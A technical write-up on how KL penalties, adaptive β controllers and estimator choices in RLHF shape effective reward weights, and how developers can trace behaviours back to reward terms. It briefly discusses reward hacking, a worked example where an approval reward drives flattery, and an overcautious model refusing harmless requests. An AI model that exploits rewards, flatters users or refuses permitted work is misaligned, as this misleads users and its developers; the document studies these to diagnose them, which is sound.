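*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training with TRL's adaptive KL control on a reward that combines the outputs of several style classifiers. The researchers searched over starting values of the KL coefficient β from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded runs that ended with a divergence above 20, which in their experience came with repetitive reward hacking. Under adaptive control, two runs with different reward weights can end with different values of β, so comparing their styles doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

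### When the policy lags behind β

The calculations so far assume that the policy reaches the optimum for the current β. In practice this takes many updates, and the controller keeps changing β in the meantime.

An idealised version shows the effect. Suppose each update maximises

E[R] − β_t KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/s) KL(π‖π_t)

where π_t is the current policy and s is the step size. In real training, clipping usually plays the role of the last term. He, Qu and colleagues, in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, study the trade-off between staying near the original policy and staying near the current one. If the current policy is the reference tilted by c_t R, the next one is the reference tilted by c_{t+1} R, where

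c_{t+1} = (c_t + s) / (1 + sβ_t)

The effective weight that the policy has reached is w_i c_t. With a constant β, c_t gradually approaches 1/β.

Suppose the reward is quality alone, the target divergence is 0.12, β starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.02. This β is already right for the target, but the policy starts at the reference, where the divergence is zero, so the controller lowers β. After about 115 updates the divergence reaches its target and the effective weight of quality is 2, as intended, but β has fallen to 0.06. The effective weight therefore keeps rising, to about 3.1 after 210 updates, when the divergence is nearly twice the target. The weight returns to 2 after about 280 updates, but by then β has risen to 1.2, so the weight falls below 2. The final weight therefore depends on when the developer stops training, even though the reward and the target stay the same.

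*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run that fits this pattern. The adaptive controller started at β = 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy moving so far from the original that the penalty dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but with much higher divergence.

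Ziegler and colleagues' rule changes log β in proportion to the error, so log β is roughly a running sum of past errors. They call the rule a proportional controller, but engineers would call it integral control, which tends to overshoot when the system responds slowly. According to Lambert, later work on constrained reinforcement learning used full PID controllers, which also respond to the current error and to how fast it is changing. Starting the controller only after the policy has had time to move would avoid the initial drop in β.

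### Schedules and separate coefficients for each example

A developer can also change β on a fixed schedule. If the reference stays the same and the policy tracks the optimum for the current β, the final policy depends only on the last value of β. For example, a run that lowers β from 0.5 to 0.05 ends at the same optimum as one that uses 0.05 throughout. If the policy lags behind that optimum, the recursion for c_t gives the effective weights for any schedule.

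When the penalty compares the policy only with its previous version, as in the 2017 rule, every value of β used during training affects the final policy. The tilts add up as in the earlier idealised updates, so after n updates the effective weight is w_i(1/β_1 + ... + 1/β_n). This weight rises with every update, even if β rises too.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate β for each training pair. If the underlying reward has several terms, each term's effective weight is five times as large on a pair with β = 0.1 as on a pair with β = 0.5, so no single set of effective weights describes the whole model.

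To choose β, the method estimates how a policy trained with a different coefficient would behave. By the closed form, the optimum at β/λ is

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ

Training already computes the outputs of both models on the right-hand side, so the estimate requires no extra computation. However, it treats the current policy as optimal for the current β and, like MOD, applies a whole-response formula to each token.

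### Resetting the reference

If the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, the tilts accumulate. After m stages that each reach their optimum, the effective weight of term i relative to the original model is

w_i (1/β_1 + ... + 1/β_m)

In the feedback example with an approval weight of 2, the first stage at a KL target of 0.12 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.26, 0.59 and 0.15. The developer then resets the reference and trains to the same target again. The measured divergence restarts at zero, β settles at 0.65, down from 0.96, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.74 and 0.19. The effective weight of quality rises from 1.05 to 2.6, and that of approval from 2.1 to 5.2. The measured divergence ends at 0.12 in both stages, but the policy's divergence from the original model is 0.44, because KL divergences aren't additive across stages.

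*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the ProRL recipe keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to avoid losing performance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) also notes that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The formula predicts this, since each reset lets the policy gain further reward. The effect of a small auxiliary term also grows with each reset, so a weight that was safe for one stage may not be safe over ten.

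### The penalty that the code really applies

Training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses. For each one, let

u = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Three common estimators are

k1 = u,  k2 = u²/2,  k3 = e^(−u) − 1 + u

The estimators k1 and k3 both average to KL(π‖π_ref) over the policy's own responses. But a correct estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct penalty, because training uses the gradient, which depends on where the code puts the estimate.

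If the code subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, training treats the estimate as a fixed number for each response and pushes the response's probability down in proportion to it. If the code adds the estimate to the loss, training differentiates the estimate, and the downward push is its derivative with respect to u, which is 1 for k1, u for k2 and 1 − e^(−u) for k3. The correct push for KL(π‖π_ref) is u.

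| Estimator | Penalty if subtracted from the reward | Penalty if added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | KL(π‖π_ref) | None, only noise |
| k3 | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | KL(π_ref‖π) |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty pushes the log-probability of every sampled response equally. Because probabilities sum to one, these pushes cancel on average, leaving the same objective as at β = 0. This would be especially harmful with an adaptive controller, which would keep raising β once the divergence exceeded its target, adding more and more noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference.

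Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that its expected gradient is the same as that of k1 in the reward, provided that the responses come from the current policy. Their proof treats a whole response as one action, so it doesn't hold if the code applies k2 to each token separately. In that case, each token's gradient leaves out the token's effect on the divergence of later tokens.

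GRPO puts the k3 estimate of the KL divergence in the loss, and the gradient of k3 explains why Vojnovic and Yun found an optimum that isn't an exponential tilt. When a response has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, the KL penalty should pull it back with a strength of 6.9, but k3 pulls with a strength of 0.999 and can never reach 1. When a response has become a tenth as likely, k3 pulls it back with a strength of 9 instead of 2.3. GRPO therefore resists a fall in a response's probability more than a rise, and w_i/β doesn't give the effective weights even when β is constant.

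Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse. Because k3 is never negative, a response that is a tenth as likely under the policy as under the reference receives a penalty of 6.7, which can make it even less likely. In the penalty shown in the table, KL(π_ref‖π) has a minus sign, so the policy can improve the objective without limit by dropping responses that the reference would give.

Experiments support most of this analysis. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. With k1 in the loss, some runs were unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like runs without a penalty. Liu and colleagues also found that k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from no penalty when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They found that k2 in the loss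 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did.

The evidence on which stable version gives better models is weaker. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss, by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the performance margin to the unbiased gradient. But the same β gives penalties of different strengths in the two versions, and they also found that a higher β lowered performance. Part of the margin could therefore come from a weaker penalty. Comparing the two versions at equal divergence would help separate these explanations.

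Further errors arise when the responses come from an older copy of the policy. According to Shah and colleagues, none of the four combinations in the table then has an unbiased gradient. Liu and colleagues note that code with the penalty in the loss commonly omits the correction for using older responses, whereas PPO's correction already covers a penalty in the reward. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask which weighting each version needs for its gradient to match the intended objective.

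The controller's estimate of the KL divergence can also be biased. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that AlpacaFarm, a framework for developing RLHF methods, replaces negative estimates with zero to reduce variance. In the policy trained on quality, u is 0.37 for the candid response, −0.43 for the mixed one and −1.63 for the flattering one. The average over the policy's responses is 0.12, but it rises to 0.26 when negative values are set to zero. If a controller used this inflated estimate to target 0.12, while the penalty was computed correctly, it would raise β from 0.5 to about 1.12. The true divergence would then be only 0.03, and the effective weight of quality would fall from 2 to 0.89.

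### What to log

To reconstruct the effective weights, a developer needs β at every update, since the starting value and the target don't determine it. The log should also include the nominal weights, any divisor from reward normalisation, and the update and checkpoint of every reference reset. It should record which KL estimator the controller uses, which one the penalty uses, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, and whether the code sums or averages the penalty over tokens. For example, averaging the penalty over a 500-token answer while leaving the reward unchanged divides the effective β by 500.

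Even a complete record of β isn't enough if the policy lags behind it. After 115 updates in the earlier simulation, w/β_t suggests an effective weight of more than 17 for quality, but the policy has reached only 2. The developer should therefore also save a sample of responses to each prompt, with their raw scores on every term and their log-probabilities under the policy and the original reference. If the policy is an exponential tilt, then for any two responses to the same prompt

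u(y₁) − u(y₂) = Σ_i λ_i [r_i(x,y₁) − r_i(x,y₂)]

A linear regression on many such pairs estimates the effective weights λ_i without using β. It requires separate raw scores for each term, because the total reward alone doesn't identify which term caused the difference.

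## Tracing a behaviour back to the reward term that caused it

When a trained model shows an unwanted behaviour, the developer has to decide which reward term to change. At the exact optimum, each term contributes a definite amount to the odds between two responses, but its contribution to the probability of a behaviour depends on the convention used to divide credit among the terms. In a real model, both contributions have to be estimated.

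### Splitting a shift in log-odds

The log-odds under the optimal policy equal the log-odds under the reference plus one contribution from each reward term. The table gives the contributions for the feedback example with an approval weight of 2.

| Comparison | Reference | Quality | Approval | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering against candid | −1.61 | −2.0 | +4.0 | +0.39 |
| Mixed against candid | −0.22 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +1.78 |
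| Flattering against mixed | −1.39 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −1.39 |

Training shifts the log-odds of flattery over candour by +2.0. The quality term contributes −2.0 and the approval term +4.0. These figures don't depend on the order in which the developer added the terms. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the same log-odds to measure how strongly a policy prefers one response to another.

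In the last row, training leaves the odds of flattery over the mixed response unchanged, but only because two sizeable contributions cancel. A developer should therefore look at the separate contributions as well as the total. The contribution of approval to flattery also depends on the alternative, and is 4.0 against the candid response and 1.2 against the mixed one.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a similar split for game-playing agents. Each agent learned a separate estimate of future reward for each term and chose actions by the sum. In two user studies, people who saw the separate estimates were better at working out an agent's priorities. The reward values alone would have misled them. In Pac-Man, a normal pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but an agent trained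 on those values concentrated on pills because the maze contains so many.

### Splitting a probability

Training raises the probability of flattery from 0.10 to 0.18. To divide this rise of 0.08 between the two reward terms, we can compute the optimal policy for every subset of them.

| Terms in the reward | Flattering | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Quality | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Approval | 0.44 | 0.52 |
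| Both | 0.18 | 0.70 |

If the developer adds the quality term first, it lowers the probability of flattery by 0.08, and the approval term then raises it by 0.16. If the developer adds approval first, it raises the probability of flattery by 0.34, and quality then lowers it by 0.26. Quality makes the mixed response less likely when it is the only term, but more likely when approval is already present, because it then takes probability mainly from flattery.

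The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a term's effect over all possible orders. For k terms, the share of term i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over the subsets of the other terms and v(S) is the probability of the behaviour when the reward contains only the terms in S. As *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, this is the only rule with four properties: the shares sum to the total change, interchangeable terms get equal shares, a term without any effect gets zero, and shares add up when games are added. In the example, quality gets −0.17 and approval +0.25.

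An alternative is to raise all the weights together from zero to their final values and add up each term's effect along the way. By the response formula, if f is 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the share of term i is

(w_i/β) ∫₀¹ Cov_t(f, r_i) dt

where the covariance is under the policy with every weight multiplied by t. This gives −0.18 for quality and +0.25 for approval, close to the Shapley values. It also takes less work when there are many terms, because it needs only policies along one path, whereas ten terms have 1,024 subsets.

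Both methods require a choice of v, which determines what the resulting values explain. For example, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Shapley values for features of an agent's surroundings had no relation to its behaviour or performance when they were computed from its predicted reward. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also warns against reading such explanations as accounts of behaviour. In the feedback example, all of the flattering response's reward comes from approval, but we can't infer from this how much approval changed the probability of flattery.

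Neither method attributes any of the change in behaviour to the KL penalty. Without any reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy at every β, so the penalty can't produce a change by itself. It only scales the changes that the reward terms produce.

### Methods for trained models

A developer who wants to trace a behaviour in a trained network has several options, with very different costs.

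| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing logged scores | Training responses with a separate score for each term | Very low if the logs exist |
| Regression on log-ratios | Log-probabilities from both models, and the raw scores | Scoring one sample of responses |
| Retraining without a term | The complete training set-up | A full run for each term and seed |
| Splitting the gradient | Access to the training process | An extra gradient computation for each term |
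| Inverse reinforcement learning | Samples from both models | Many samples, and training a reward network |

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a successful search of this kind, with much more evidence than the company gave for the GPT-4o update. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. For a rare word, a 175% rise shifts the log-odds by only about 1, so even a small effective weight could have caused it.

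The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then compared the scores of responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of other responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words. This comparison applies the response formula directly, including its restriction to responses to the same prompt.

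OpenAI applied the reward only on prompts with the Nerdy personality, but the creature words also became more common on other prompts, by nearly the same proportion. The closed form can't explain this spread, but training a network with shared parameters could have raised the log-odds of these words by a similar amount on all prompts. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, and it says that reusing a model's own responses as training data can reinforce a habit. By that stage the data was part of the cause, so removing the reward term alone might not have been enough.

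OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. It did not report a run that removed only the reward, so how much each change contributed is unknown. The evidence that the reward started the habit is still strong, because the scores, the location of the words and their rise during training all point to the same reward term.

### Regression on log-ratios

At the optimum, the regression described earlier recovers the effective weights from the log-ratio u = log(π/π_ref) and the raw scores. In the feedback example, fitting it to the three responses gives weights of exactly 2 for quality and 4 for approval.

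When reward terms are correlated, small errors in the log-ratios can cause large errors in the estimated weights. With the original scores, an error of 0.1 in the log-ratio of the mixed response changes both estimates by 0.33. If that response had scored 0.41 on approval instead of 0.7, approval would be almost exactly 1 − q, and the same error would change both estimates by 10. Omitting a term also distorts the estimated weights of the others. A regression on approval alone, fitted to all three pairs of responses, would give approval an effective weight of about 2.2 instead of 4.

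In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested whether the log-ratios of real models add up in this way. They trained one policy per reward, mostly from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and multiplied the policies with the appropriate exponents, as MOD does. They compared the result with a policy trained directly on the combined reward. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the product was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single-reward policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

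The next table gives the divergence between the product and the directly trained policy, as a fraction of the divergence between the reference and that policy. The figures are medians, and a value below 1 means the product is closer to the directly trained policy than the reference is.

| Training method and rewards | Combined rewards tested | Relative divergence | Product closer |
|---|---|---|---|
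| GRPO, simple text measures | 32 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, the same measures | 32 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, general reward models | 8 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

Additivity therefore holds fairly well for models trained on their own responses, and poorly for models trained on fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Products of the DPO models still recovered most of the reward gain, so a similar reward is weak evidence of a similar policy. For the GRPO and DPO models, Hamidieh and colleagues had to rescale the combined log-ratio because both methods discard the scale of the reward. A regression on such models can show the relative influence of the terms but not the value of w_i/β. If nobody logged β, a regression can't separate it from the nominal weights either.

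They also found that the log-ratios of 20 models they trained on different text measures varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Different rewards therefore tend to change a model in similar ways. A change caused by one term can look much like a change caused by another, so a good fit doesn't prove that the fitted terms were responsible.

A poor sample can also hide the cause. If the policy occasionally exploits the reward but the sample contains no such response, the regression may fit the sample almost perfectly. Hamidieh and colleagues show that such a response can dominate the divergence between the real and predicted policies without affecting the fit. The developer should therefore sample from the trained model as well as the reference model, and add examples of the behaviour being investigated.

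### Retraining without one term

Training a second model without the suspected term is the most direct test, because it includes everything the closed form leaves out, such as unfinished training and variation between prompts. It measures the effect of removing the term from the full reward, which differs from the term's share. In the feedback example, removing approval lowers flattery by 0.16, and removing quality raises it by 0.26. Treating these as contributions of +0.16 and −0.26 gives a total of −0.10, but training raised flattery by 0.08.

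With group normalisation or an adaptive KL controller, removing one reward term also changes the effective weights of the others. To isolate that term's effect, the developer has to replay the normalisation divisors and β values from the original run.

Random variation between training runs also makes tracing difficult. In one of Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, the first run differed more from a second run on the same reward than from a product of five policies trained on other reward models. A single retrained model could therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing term. Training matched pairs of models with several seeds, as Li and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

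If the policy is close to its optimum, a developer can estimate the effect without retraining by reweighting samples from the trained model:

π_without(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−(w_i/β) r_i(x,y))

In the example, reweighting the samples to remove the approval term reproduces the policy trained on quality alone. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 samples are only as informative as about 220 equally weighted ones. At β = 0.05, the trained policy would give the candid response about twice in a billion samples, so a set of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no candid responses to reweight.

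### Splitting the gradient

During training, the gradient of the objective is exactly a sum:

∇J = Σ_i w_i ∇E[r_i] − β ∇KL(π‖π_ref)

A developer can compute each term's part separately and see which terms are making a behaviour more or less likely at that point in training. GRPO allows a version that needs even less compute, because a response's advantage is the sum of one part per term, all divided by the same number.

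The gradient at one point in training doesn't explain how the policy reached that point. At the optimum, the contributions from the reward terms and the KL penalty sum to zero. In the feedback example, each reward term's force on flattery is its covariance with flattery, which is +0.116 for approval and −0.095 for quality. The KL penalty supplies the remaining −0.021. It pushes flattery down here because flattery has become more common than in the reference policy. If training had made flattery rarer than in the reference by suppressing it relative to everything else, the penalty would push it up.

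To explain the total change, the developer has to add up each reward term's contributions over the whole run, which gives a path attribution along the route training took. Common optimisers such as Adam complicate this because they divide each parameter's update by a running measure of the total gradient, so one term's contribution depends on the size of the others.

### Did the KL penalty flatten the summaries?

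Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, used gradient splitting to study the loss of emotion in summaries. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and measured the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores. A lower variance means more of the summaries are neutral.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
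| Starting model | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained model's versions more neutral, so the effect probably isn't an artefact of the sentiment classifier. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the KL penalty, which they say accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words.

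Their table splits the attribution for each part of the objective into a positive and a negative share that sum to one: 0.18 and 0.82 for the KL penalty, 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward model, and 0.25 and 0.75 for PPO's clipping. The 82% is therefore the negative share of the penalty's own attribution, not the penalty's share of all negative attribution. Calculating the penalty's share of all negative attribution would require the total attribution for each part, which the table omits. If the three totals were equal, that share would be 38%.

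The attribution formula also has a problem. It defines the KL loss as log(π/π_ref) and differentiates it with respect to a token's log-probability. Taken literally, this derivative is 1 for every token, whatever its probability under the reference model, so a score built on it can't show whether the penalty pulls a token towards or away from that model. Using the k1 estimator in the loss has the same defect.

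The effect of β is the most puzzling result. A higher β should hold the policy closer to the starting model, and a large enough β should return the variance to 0.210, but in the experiments the variance moved steadily further from that value as β rose. The closed form does allow a single trait to move back and forth as β changes, as the mixed response does when the weight on approval rises. The summaries at β = 0.05 could therefore have been far from the starting model in other ways and matched its variance closely only by coincidence. The measured KL divergence at each β would show whether this happened.

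If the divergence also rose with β, something in the training must differ from the stated objective. A penalty with the wrong sign is unlikely, because it would probably have produced gibberish, and the summaries' overlap with the reference summaries rose slightly. The code could have compared the policy with a more neutral model than the one in the first row of the table. It could also have used the faulty penalty described earlier, which subtracts the k3 estimator from the reward. Neither error would explain the DPO results, unless both PPO and DPO used the wrong reference model. In DPO, the initial gradient is proportional to β, so a higher β could move the model further in a short run, although Adam largely cancels this difference.

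Krasitskii and colleagues also weakened the penalty on emotional words by 30% or 50%. The variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 and 0.167 respectively, recovering 42% and 52% of the loss. This is better evidence than the gradient shares that the penalty mattered in their set-up, because they changed the penalty and measured the result. But if the reward suppressed the emotional words and the penalty counteracted this, weakening the penalty should have made the summaries more neutral. Both experiments therefore suggest that the penalty in the code did something other than hold the policy near the starting model. A developer with the same symptom should check the training code before changing the KL term.

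### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Outside researchers often have neither the reward terms nor the training logs. They can instead use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward that would explain the behaviour.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, recovered rewards from small Pythia models that they had trained to be less toxic. These rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model. For a 70-million-parameter model whose original training had gone badly, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The method learned from pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, so the researchers had already specified the trait to look for. Finding an unknown reward term would be harder.

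Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many different rewards fit equally well. Of the 60 versions of the reward they saved during one run, eight performed similarly but assigned very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Adding a constant to every score does not change the policy, but the scores' scale and their behaviour on new text do matter.

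*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that follows the closed form more closely. The method trains a network to pick out one response from the trained model when it is mixed with four from the starting model. The ideal score for this task is the log-ratio u plus a constant for each prompt. Anyone who can read both models' log-probabilities can compute that score directly, so the method is mainly useful when only samples are available. It estimates the combined reward divided by β, and separating the terms takes a further step.

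In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true one. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues then trained a new policy on the recovered reward, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original trained model about 48% of the time. Their description of the two rewards as functionally equivalent seems too strong, because the new policy's divergence from the original trained model was 0.024, still about half of the starting model's 0.046.

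To split the recovered reward, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features. Each feature adds to the score in proportion to its activity, much as each known term adds to the log-odds. They flagged features whose contributions were unusually large on examples of bad behaviour. For a model with a length bias, 22 features fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

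Penalising the flagged features of an overcautious model cut its refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly raised its refusal rate on harmful ones. This result is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the labels are. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it can explain a known problem but is unlikely to reveal a new one.

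### Looking inside a learned reward

When the responsible term is a learned reward model, the developer needs to know what within it favours the behaviour. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) provides software for this. Most reward models compute the score by multiplying their final internal state by a fixed list of weights. Because that state is a sum of contributions from the layers, the score splits exactly into one part per layer component.

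Nadaf tested whether these parts predict the effect of an intervention. He swapped a component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the change in the score. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and its causal effect was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, across about 695 pairs of answers each. The exact split therefore did not reliably show which components mattered, probably because later layers respond to earlier ones and can compensate for a change, which simple addition leaves out.

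The software can also compare reward terms by the angle between their weight vectors and flag pairs that point in opposite directions. This could warn a developer that two terms will be hard to separate by regression. A better check is the correlation between their scores on responses to the same prompt, because two terms with perpendicular weight vectors can still have strongly correlated scores if the features they measure usually occur together.
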